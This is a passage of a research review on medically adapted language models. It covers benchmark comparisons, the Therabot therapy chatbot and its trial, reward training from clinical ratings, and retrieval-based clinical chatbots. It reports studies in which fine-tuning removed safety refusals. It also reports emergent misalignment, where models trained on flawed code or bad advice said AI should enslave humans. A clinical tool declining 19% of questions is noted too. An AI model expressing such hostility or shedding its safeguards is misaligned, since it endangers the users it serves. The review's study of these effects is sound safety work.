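Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that early comparisons were often unfair. Developers had compared their medical models with general models of other sizes, or used the same prompt for every model although it suited some better than others. Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with the models they were built from, chose the best prompt for each model and tested whether the differences could be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, the medical model was better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse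 in 56.7%. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), used exam-style questions and found the medical model better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%.

The picture in 2026 is more favourable to medical training, but mainly on some kinds of test. Google's general Gemma 3 and medical MedGemma models appear in three studies:

- Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on a collection of 30 medical tests, and summarised the 19 with clear right answers as an average win rate.
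- Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, asked series of linked questions about 967 patients' hospital discharge summaries, and also asked which part of the record supported each answer.
- Ren and colleagues used eight existing sets of mostly exam-style questions, and their own MR-Bench, in which a model chooses medications and procedures for 1,000 real hospital admissions.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
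|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medmarks, win rate | 32.1% | 37.8% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Eight existing question sets | 44.0% | 51.6% | – | – |
| EHRNote-ChatQA, answers | 66.69% | 62.08% | 89.91% | 88.10% |
| EHRNote-ChatQA, supporting evidence | 47.66% | 49.50% | 75.25% | 70.71% |
| MR-Bench | 37.1% | 26.9% | – | – |

MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on tests that mostly measure medical knowledge and worse on nearly all those that require working from a patient's record. The larger models were only 1.8 points apart on individual answers, but errors add up over a conversation. Gemma 3 27B answered every question about a patient correctly in 50.6% of conversations, compared with 43.4% for MedGemma 27B.

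However, medical training doesn't always make a model worse with hospital records. On MR-Bench, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B called UltraMedical scored 40.9%, compared with 28.5% for the general model. The gain seems to depend a good deal on the starting model. HuatuoGPT-o1's medical training raised a Llama model's score from 28.5% to 37.3%, but raised a Qwen model's score only from 40.4% to 41.0%. MR-Bench and EHRNote-ChatQA use records from the same Boston hospital, so other hospitals' records might give different results.

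### How much of the difference comes from medical text

Comparing even a well-matched pair of models does not fully isolate the effect of the data. MedGemma and Gemma 3 share the same pretrained model, but Google also gave them different instruction training, which could explain some of MedGemma's lower scores. On Medmarks, the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M2 beats the Qwen model it came from, but its developers also trained it to reason at length before answering, which the Qwen model does not do. Jeong and colleagues add that a general model may already have been trained on the same medical articles, in which case the comparison shows only the effect of training on them again.

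Doll and colleagues' German experiment controls for the possibility that any further training might help. They trained one copy of a general Qwen model with 7 billion weights on their medical corpus and another on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. Average accuracy on four German medical tests was 59.1% for the original model, 61.7% after training on the random text and 64.9% after training on the medical text.

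Nearly half of the improvement therefore came without medical text, probably because the model was trained on more German. The remaining 3.2 points are some evidence that the medical text helped, but each average has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and on one of the four tests the model trained on random text scored slightly higher.

### Medical models and the largest general models

A hospital choosing a chatbot may care more about which model gives the best answers than about isolating the effect of the training data. On MR-Bench, the best small medical model scored 43.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 64.1%.

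*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from online medical communities, each with a checklist drawn from verified doctors' replies. GPT-5.2 earned 39.2% of the available points. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, earned 25.6%, and MedGemma 27B earned only 5.9%. An automatic grader scored the models' answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with physicians' scores.

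These gaps are weak evidence about the value of medical text, because the models also differ in size, age and training methods. GPT-5.2 has no medical counterpart with the same design. General models can also differ from each other by more than the best general model differs from the best medical one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3%, less than half of GPT-5.2's score and well below Baichuan-M3's. The results do show that a medical label is a poor guide when choosing a model. They don't cover products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool, which draw on a library when they answer.

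### Where breadth helps and where specialised text wins

To answer medical questions, a model has to understand patients' own wording, such as the nursing mother's "BM", as well as medical facts. Narrow training can also weaken a model in other languages. AlphaMed, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 59.0% on Ren and colleagues' eight question sets, up from 51.5%, but its score on the Chinese set fell from 42.5% to 29.4%.

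Qwen3-8B, a newer general model without special medical training, averaged 66.0% on those eight sets, compared with 61.3% for the best of the 13 medical models. Learning to work through mathematics or code may help a model weigh several findings about a patient, though the study does not separate this effect from other improvements in Qwen3.

Applying a known fact to a particular patient is often the hardest part of answering a medical question. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of error in the 100 worst replies from each of several leading models. Neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug, accounted for 35% to 48% of errors. Applying a guideline too generally accounted for another 22% to 32%. Missing knowledge and invented facts each accounted for no more than about 8%. Training on more textbooks would probably do little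 to reduce the first two kinds of error.

Training on specialised text still clearly helps small models. After medical training and merging with the original weights, Doll and colleagues' 7-billion-weight Qwen model won 31% of comparisons with a general model of 24 billion weights, up from 9%. This is useful to a hospital that must keep patients' data on its own computers and cannot run a very large model. The same process slightly raised the 24-billion-weight model's test scores, but an automatic judge preferred the original model's replies in conversation.

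Training on medical text is also useful for local records, since a hospital's abbreviations and writing habits hardly appear on the web. A third use is in specialties with little public text. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the medical model MedS³-8B answered 83.9% of questions about rare diseases correctly, compared with 73.5% for the Llama model it came from and 77.8% for Qwen3-8B. In LiveMedBench, models did poorly in dentistry, children's surgery and allergy. Training on text from those fields might help too, but LiveMedBench did not test this.

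### Few tests measure harm

Most of these figures measure accuracy, which counts a wrong answer about anatomy the same as one that could kill a patient. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that Medmarks does little to evaluate safety. LiveMedBench scores safety separately, with error rates of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.4% for Baichuan-M3.

Doll and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to count faults in replies to 216 medical questions. In both of their 7-billion-parameter models, medical training and merging reduced invented facts, omissions and overconfidence. This is some of the best evidence that medical text can make a model's ordinary answers safer, although no clinician checked the counts. One of the two models also mixed languages in 207 of its replies, up from 12.

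The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that medical models invented facts more often than general ones. A median of 51.3% of the medical models' answers were free of invented facts, compared with 76.6% for general models, though the two groups performed about equally well overall. The review suggests that narrow training makes a model too likely to identify a familiar pattern when a case is unclear. But the two groups consist of different models, and such groups can be badly matched. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), for example, tests reasoning models such as o3-mini alongside medical models from 2023.

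Requests that a model should refuse or handle with caution are a different matter. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 of them, on subjects such as overdose, covert poisoning and dangerous drug combinations. A GPT-5 judge found unsafe content in this share of replies:

| Model | Built on Llama 3.1 8B | Built on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat model | 1.6% | 20.7% |
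| General model with further fine-tuning (FuseChat) | 4.5% | 26.9% |
| Medical model (Aloe) | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| Medical model (Medical-Finetuned) | 4.8% | – |
| Medical model (UltraMedical) | 61.2% | – |

All four medical models did worse than the general chat model from the same family. The medical text may not be the main cause, since fine-tuning of any kind can weaken safeguards, and FuseChat, which is not a medical model, also did worse. But UltraMedical's rate is far too high to be explained by a small side effect. UltraMedical also did much better than its starting model on MR-Bench, so a hospital that tested only for accuracy would have had no warning.

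Nakao and Takemoto (2026) got a different result in a test with a simulated care robot. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, they gave models 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Across 14 medical models and their general counterparts, medical training did not significantly improve safety overall. The effect varied between model families, and UltraMedical was safer than its counterpart. A model can plausibly get better at refusing to push a patient out of bed while getting worse at withholding details about poisons, because these are different skills.

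Medical training examples can also be unsafe. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports unsafe answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a medical fine-tuning collection, and warns that training on them may amplify unsafe behaviour. For the study, a language model revised 45,000 of the answers to remove risks such as overconfident diagnosis and stigmatising language, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the revisions.

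## Training on dialogue written by clinicians

Medical articles rarely show how to reply to a frightened person. Developers can teach a chatbot this by fine-tuning it on sample conversations in which experts wrote both the patient's messages and the replies. The best-documented example is Therabot, a therapy chatbot that the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz have been developing at Dartmouth College since 2019.

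### Three versions of Therabot

In Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Jacobson says the team tried two other kinds of data before writing its own. It started with hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. This was reasonable because research on networks for cancer survivors had found that taking part improved members' mental health. But when the developers typed that they were feeling depressed and asked what to do, the model continued the thread as another forum member with depression might. In Jacobson's paraphrase, it replied that it felt depressed every day, could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

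The team then trained a model on thousands of videos that student therapists watch to learn how sessions should go. The model answered the same message with "mm-hmm". Within about five exchanges it would often blame the user's problems on their mother or parents, whom nobody had mentioned. The developers rated about one reply in ten as both personal and clinically acceptable.

When a therapist in the videos says "mm-hmm", it can be a good response because the patient can see the therapist's face, but it's useless in a chat window. Text from qualified professionals can therefore be bad training data if they produced it for a different medium.

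For the third version of Therabot, team members worked through treatment manuals that researchers had tested in randomised trials. They picked out the techniques that would work in a chat, invented patients with particular problems and personalities, and wrote the replies they wanted the chatbot to give. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training set. About six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the developers rated nine in ten of its replies as acceptable.

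The developers spent roughly the next two years looking for dangerous replies. For example, models tended to help any user who wanted to lose weight, including one who might have an eating disorder. Each time the developers found a gap like this, they wrote more dialogues to cover it.

This history fits how fine-tuning works, since each model reproduced the habits of the people in its data. But the account comes from the developers, who rated the replies themselves. They did not run a controlled experiment, and they haven't shown that the model's size or the amount of training stayed the same between versions. The improvement from one in ten to nine in ten is so large that the data probably explain much of it, though not necessarily all.

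The version that patients later used was also a different model from the one that received the nine-in-ten rating. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a combination of Falcon-7B and Llama 2 70B, two general models from 2023. The Dartmouth team fine-tuned them with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Valley News (2026) reports Heinz as saying that the team trained its own model from scratch, but he may have meant the dataset, which the team did create from scratch. If Olisaeloka and colleagues are right, Therabot's general knowledge and command of language still come mostly from web text.

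### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, March 2025) was the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

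For four weeks the app invited users to chat every day, and for another four they could keep using it without reminders. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that after eight weeks, Therabot users had improved by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight.

These percentages compare Therabot users with their own scores at the start. People on the waiting list improved too, as the average falls in points in the published paper show:

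| Symptoms | Therabot users, percentage fall | Therabot users, fall in points | Waiting list, fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 31% | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Body image and weight concerns | 19% | 10.23 | 3.70 |

Each row uses a different questionnaire, so the points can't be compared between rows. For depression, people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as the Therabot group. People often seek help when they feel worst, and some then recover without treatment. Those on the waiting list were also free to get other care. The difference between the groups is still large, about the size found in trials of ordinary talking therapy.

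Of the people offered Therabot, 95% used it, sending an average of 260 messages over about six hours. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message, usually within an hour. According to Heinz and colleagues, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot's inappropriate replies 13 times. A separate classifier also screened for signs of a crisis. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when the classifier detected any, the app displayed a flashing button for emergency services and crisis lines, and a staff member called or texted the user.

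### Why the trial cannot isolate the training data

The waiting-list group had no chatbot, so the trial measured the combined effect of everything the Therabot group received. That included the expert-written dialogues, two large general models, a system prompt, the crisis classifier, daily reminders and the participants' knowledge that researchers were watching them. A general-purpose chatbot in the same app, with the same staff, might have done nearly as well or much worse.

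To isolate the effect of training on clinicians' dialogues, researchers would have to give two groups the same base model, app and supervision, and fine-tune only one group's chatbot on the dialogues. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to this design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot study that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. But the two chatbots differ in more than their training data, and a study with about 60 people in each group could easily miss a modest difference between them.

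Jacobson chose a waiting list as the control because he first wanted to know how Therabot compared with no treatment, which is what many people with depression get. He told Maximum Fun, a podcast network, that the trial was not convincing enough to justify releasing Therabot. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), he said he wanted to compare Therabot with human therapists next, and that people should not assume the results apply to other AI products.

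Further evidence has been slow to arrive. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes several trials as finishing or about to start, but gives no results. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only to people in research studies. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review of chatbots for eating disorders, calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another treatment. It also notes that participants in the Therabot trial's eating disorder group were at risk but did not have an established disorder.

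Companies have released similar products on less evidence. Slingshot, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, published a study of about 300 users, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The users' symptoms fell considerably, but the study had no control group. People on Therabot's waiting list also improved, which is a good reason not to credit the whole fall to Ash.

### What expert dialogue costs and whose judgement it contains

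Jacobson estimates that about 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours creating Therabot's data, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Most developers have done far less. Of the 21 mental health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, 12 used fine-tuning. The developers of one, VCounselor, trained it on 80 annotated counselling cases. The developers of another, TeaBot, used 240 examples of distorted thinking that psychology students collected and a licensed psychologist checked.

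A cheaper option, as with medical questions and answers, is to have a larger model write the therapy sessions. *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) used a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights to write transcripts, then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on them. Another language model played the patients in the tests. This approach saves nearly all of the writing time, but the smaller models then learn what good therapy is from the larger model's transcripts.

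The term "expert-written" can also overstate the writers' expertise. Postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates wrote Therabot's dialogues, although they worked from tested manuals and reviewed each other's work. Most of the techniques came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

The dialogues also contain decisions that good therapists could disagree about. Therabot offers something practical early on, whereas a psychologist might first spend several hours on assessment. It tries to get users to question their own beliefs instead of telling them they are wrong. It keeps talking to a person in crisis because Jacobson thinks ending the conversation could do serious harm. Hepburn's *AI and Mental Health* quotes him as saying much of the training data is for such moments.

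In an interview with Valley News, Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no connection to the project, praised Therabot's clinical data and its basis in CBT. But he argued that therapy begins with working out who the patient is, which depends partly on behaviour and emotional reactions. Because these never appear in the text, training on more dialogues wouldn't solve the problem.

### Outside the dialogues

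Some participants in the trial brought up a problem the writers had not expected. They described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections and asked how to treat them. The developers wanted Therabot to send these people to a doctor. Instead, it offered its own assessment and suggested treatments. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but staff contacted everyone who had received it and recommended that they see a doctor.

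Therabot's underlying general models probably learned this medical information from web text. Fine-tuning on therapy dialogues taught Therabot how to respond to anxiety, but not to stop when the subject changed. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay within its subject also has to write examples of it doing so, such as when a user mentions a rash halfway through a conversation about a divorce. The writers have to guess which other subjects users will bring up.

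This is also why the team is extending Therabot one group at a time. In his interview with Maximum Fun, Jacobson mentioned adaptations for people with cannabis use disorder and for young adults, and said each new trial should make the system work better in other settings.

### Training on real therapy sessions

Records of real therapy contain problems that no writer would think to invent, and a company that already provides therapy has many such records. Talkspace, which has let people text with licensed therapists since 2012, launched an AI guide called Tee in June 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, the company built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Talkspace says Tee does not provide therapy or diagnose anyone. Its chief executive, Jon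 Cohen, told TD Securities that the company built its model by fine-tuning other language models, so Tee also starts from general pretraining.

Text messages between therapists and clients are closer to a chatbot's task than transcripts of spoken sessions, and a model trained on them should give fewer filler replies such as "mm-hmm". Appointment notes are less suitable because they record what happened but not what the therapist said. Some real sessions are mediocre, and a model learns from these as readily as from good ones unless someone checks the replies or links them to how patients fared.

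Consent is the greater problem. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* describes how a client's conversations became evidence in a lawsuit. The journalist told CrisisTalk that the client had used Talkspace through her employer, a hospital system in Kansas, whose lawyers subpoenaed her records, including transcripts of her messages. The case did not concern AI training, but it shows how much a text-based service keeps and how little of this a client may have expected when agreeing to its terms. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted the careful consent process in ordinary therapy with that of an app, where people "just click it".

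WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous website that offered to buy recordings of therapy sessions. Jackson, a psychologist who chairs the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, suspected that the buyer wanted to train a chatbot. Therapists have long used recordings to learn their job, but Jackson's clients had agreed to be recorded under specific conditions.

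Other companies are vague about where their data come from. Ash's website says Slingshot trained the chatbot on "proprietary expert data", which could mean dialogues that experts wrote for training or records of sessions with patients. The two sources would raise very different questions about consent.

The Dartmouth team has never trained Therabot on conversations from its studies. Heinz told Valley News that this would require every participant's consent, and that removing names would not be enough because the details of someone's life can identify them. Using invented patients avoids this problem, which is probably the strongest argument for paying people to write dialogues. But the chatbot then learns only from patients its writers can imagine.

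### Training on clinical ratings

Clinicians can also judge replies instead of writing them. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score highly on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The scale rates each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and agreeing on homework, from 0 to 6. The researchers added four safety violations: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address serious trouble with daily life. The last three are omissions, which ordinary preference training can easily miss.

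Two licensed CBT practitioners rated 116 conversations between language models playing therapist and patient. The researchers used these ratings to check an automatic judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then scored the conversations during training. In slightly different notation from theirs, the reward for a conversation $d$ is

$$R(d)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i(d)}{6}-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\lambda_j\,v_j(d)$$

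Here $s_i(d)$ is the score for skill $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. $v_j(d)$ is 1 if violation $j$ occurs anywhere in the conversation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty for it. Reinforcement learning trained the model on this reward in conversations with simulated patients based on about 13,000 profiles.

Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating then compared the model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training. The skill score here runs from 0 to 1, and the other rows give the share of conversations with each violation:

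| Clinicians' rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Gives medical opinion or medication | 0% | 0% |
| Fails to address crisis | 50% | 20% |
| Fails to address abuse | 20% | 20% |
| Fails to address trouble with daily life | 80% | 40% |

This is a large improvement, though the researchers held back only 20 patient profiles for testing, all simulated. Missing a crisis in a fifth of conversations would also be unacceptable in a clinic. Better therapy technique did not by itself make the model safer. When the researchers removed the safety penalties, the automatic judge found violations at an average rate of 43%, compared with 13% with the penalties and 38% before any training.

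The formula has nine skills because the researchers dropped two on which the practitioners' ratings differed too much. One was guided discovery, or asking questions that lead patients to their own conclusions. This is very close to how Jacobson wants Therabot to challenge a user's beliefs. If trained clinicians can't agree on whether a conversation contains good guided discovery, a dataset of expert dialogues will probably reflect its writers' taste without showing the disagreement that ratings reveal.

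Ratings also take much less work than 100,000 hours of writing. But the trained model only scored in the same range as some general models that were just given a prompt. The automatic judge gave OpenAI's o3-mini a skill score of 0.65. As with medical text, special training may help small models most.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that the examples never mention, even when clinicians wrote the examples. The same weights produce the model's replies about grief, tax and explosives, so training that changes one kind of reply can affect the others. A dataset of therapy dialogues may contain no dangerous requests, and therefore no examples that reinforce refusing them.

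For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbot models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and then sent the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of clearly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of a small Llama 2 chat model rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Examples in which the assistant always does what the user asks seem to be enough to weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody is trying to make it less safe.

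The researchers could also remove the safeguards deliberately by fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples. Mixing safety examples into the ordinary data reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it. Fine-tuning on school mathematics also weakened the safeguards of the SafeLM models.

Therapy dialogues might carry more of this risk than mathematics, because good therapists accept much of what patients say and rarely refuse outright. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used therapy dialogues. A developer can reduce the risk by including examples of when to refuse or refer, and by repeating the general safety tests after fine-tuning, including on subjects unrelated to therapy. Therabot's separate crisis classifier is also a sensible precaution, because further training of the chatbot does not change it.

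### How narrow bad advice spreads

Training a model on bad examples of one task can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous suggestions to a user who was bored. Emergent misalignment has become the usual name for this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour.

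When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned from the same flawed code but did not become broadly harmful. So the flaws alone do not explain the result. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. A web-trained model similarly uses cues in a prompt to infer who is likely to be writing.

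Training on bad medical advice can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. The trained models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with as few as 500 million weights, so a hospital could produce it even in a model small enough to run on a laptop.

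### What errors in a curated dataset do

In those experiments, every example in the harmful dataset was bad. The scattered mistakes in a carefully reviewed dataset are much less likely to teach a model to act like a malicious assistant. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested mixtures of correct and incorrect advice. Broadly harmful behaviour appeared only when the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold, which was between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. They also reversed the behaviour by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

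*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, another study from 2025, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in health, law, finance and programming. When only 10% to 25% of the data was incorrect, the model already did much worse in the subject it was learning, while its moral behaviour changed far less. A test for hostile or unethical answers would therefore miss most of the harm.

A dataset with a low average error rate can also be mostly wrong on one subject. Suppose a team writes 10,000 dialogues, 4% of them contain a mistake, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the mistakes. The remaining 100 flawed dialogues make up 1% of the dataset, far below any level at which the OpenAI researchers saw broad harm. But if the dataset has only 80 dialogues about stopping antidepressants, and 60 of them are flawed because the writers all relied on the same outdated page, then 75% of the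 fine-tuning dialogues on that subject are wrong.

A colleague is the reviewer least likely to catch this kind of mistake, because they may have learned from the same page. It would be better for someone outside the team to check all the dialogues on each high-risk subject together, so that a repeated error stands out. Dialogues that show bad therapy on purpose, for example to teach a model to recognise it, should include a note that clearly explains this. Betley and colleagues' result with the computer security class suggests that such an explanation can matter as much as the flawed example.

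## Answering only from a chosen library

Fine-tuning on good dialogues changes how a model talks, but its facts still come from its weights. To control the facts, a developer can have the model retrieve text from a chosen library and answer from it. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that hundreds of thousands of American doctors use clinical chatbots, and that most of these products answer only from a chosen library. Two of the best known, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, serve clinicians, not patients. OpenEvidence is free for verified American clinicians and carries advertisements. When Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, its library included PubMed articles and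 FDA drug labels. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, also list the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews among its partners.

UpToDate Expert AI has a much narrower library than a chatbot that draws on the work of thousands of research groups. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer, publishes UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and the chatbot uses only the company's own content, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI*.

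### A drug-dose question, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to give a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg. The recommended dose on the American label is 5 mg twice a day for most such patients, but half that for anyone with at least two of three features: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and raised creatinine, a possible sign of weak kidneys. This patient meets the age and weight criteria, so the right answer is 2.5 mg twice a day. The full dose would raise the risk of serious bleeding.

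Long before the doctor types anything, somebody has to choose the library. If it holds only reports of clinical trials, the label's rule may not be in it at all. Nor is published medical text reliable just because it is published. Siau (2025), in *Please stay seated*, warns of flawed methods, invalid abstracts and guidelines that contradict each other. And on some questions there is nothing to find. Low and colleagues put 50 clinical questions to OpenEvidence and had nine physicians grade the answers. The physicians judged 37% of them relevant and based on evidence where published research existed, but only 8.7% where it did not. (Low and several colleagues worked for Atropos Health, which sells a rival system that did better in the same test, and the graders could tell the systems apart.)

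The next step is the search. Software has already split the library into passages and turned each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the doctor's question and compares the two, commonly with the cosine similarity

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ a passage's. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software keeps the passages with the highest scores, perhaps 16 of them.

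A passage can resemble the question without answering it. Apixaban also treats clots in the leg, at a starting dose of 10 mg twice a day, and a passage about that use contains most of the same words as the doctor's question. Such misses are common. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or three to four per question, and that nearly a third of questions had no relevant passages among the 16.

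The software then pastes the passages into the model's context, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The answer can depend heavily on how the software split the documents. One passage might end with the sentence that gives the usual 5 mg dose, and the next might begin with the rule about halving it. If the software includes only the first passage, the model will probably give this patient the wrong dose, even though the passage is accurate.

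Even with the full rule in its context, the model can misapply it, for instance by requiring all three features instead of two. If the passages give no dose, the model may supply one from its training data. Most web text about apixaban and atrial fibrillation presumably mentions 5 mg, so the model would likely give that dose. Instructing the model to use only the passages makes this less likely but cannot prevent it, because the instruction is just more text in the context.

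Something similar may explain a result in *Battle of the Bots*, which put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 AI tools. A guideline lists smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, but most of the tools chose more familiar conditions, such as diabetes, kidney disease or high blood pressure. It is unclear whether each tool had found the guideline, so the tools may have failed either to find it or to read it correctly.

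A simple safeguard is for the answer to state its assumptions. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2025), UpToDate Expert AI does this, for example by specifying that a recommendation is for an adult and not a child. If a reply began "for patients under 80 with normal weight and kidney function", the doctor would have a good chance of catching the apixaban mistake.

Finally, the software attaches citations, and retrieval has its clearest advantage here. When Low and colleagues asked general-purpose models from 2024 for references, more than 40% of those from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 could not be found, nor could about a quarter of ChatGPT-4's. OpenEvidence invented none. But a wrong answer can still have a real citation. The link to the apixaban label would look the same whether the answer gave 5 mg or 2.5 mg, and the doctor would have to open it to check. In July 2026 OpenEvidence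 added letter grades for its answers, based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. These grades rate the evidence, so they would not show whether the model had misread it.

### General-purpose models ahead

A chatbot with a library can go wrong in many places, so it may not beat a good general-purpose model. A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, who also worked on the data-poisoning simulation with the Pile, tested whether it does. The first version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 questions from two public collections. These were MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with checklists for scoring the replies.

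According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the test used an OpenAI benchmark and an OpenAI model as the only grader, and that another OpenAI model scored near the top. The team replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. It also switched to newer general-purpose models and added 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's private version of GPT.

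Twelve American clinicians rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. *Nature Medicine* published the study on June 12, 2026. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives these results:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
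| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The last row is for the summary that appears above ordinary Google search results. Doctors get this summary without asking for it, and it did about as well as the two products made for doctors.

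All twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts, though 100 questions are too few to detect rare dangers. The general-purpose models declined to answer 1% to 3% of the questions. UpToDate Expert AI declined 19%, as one might expect of a chatbot limited to a single publisher's library.

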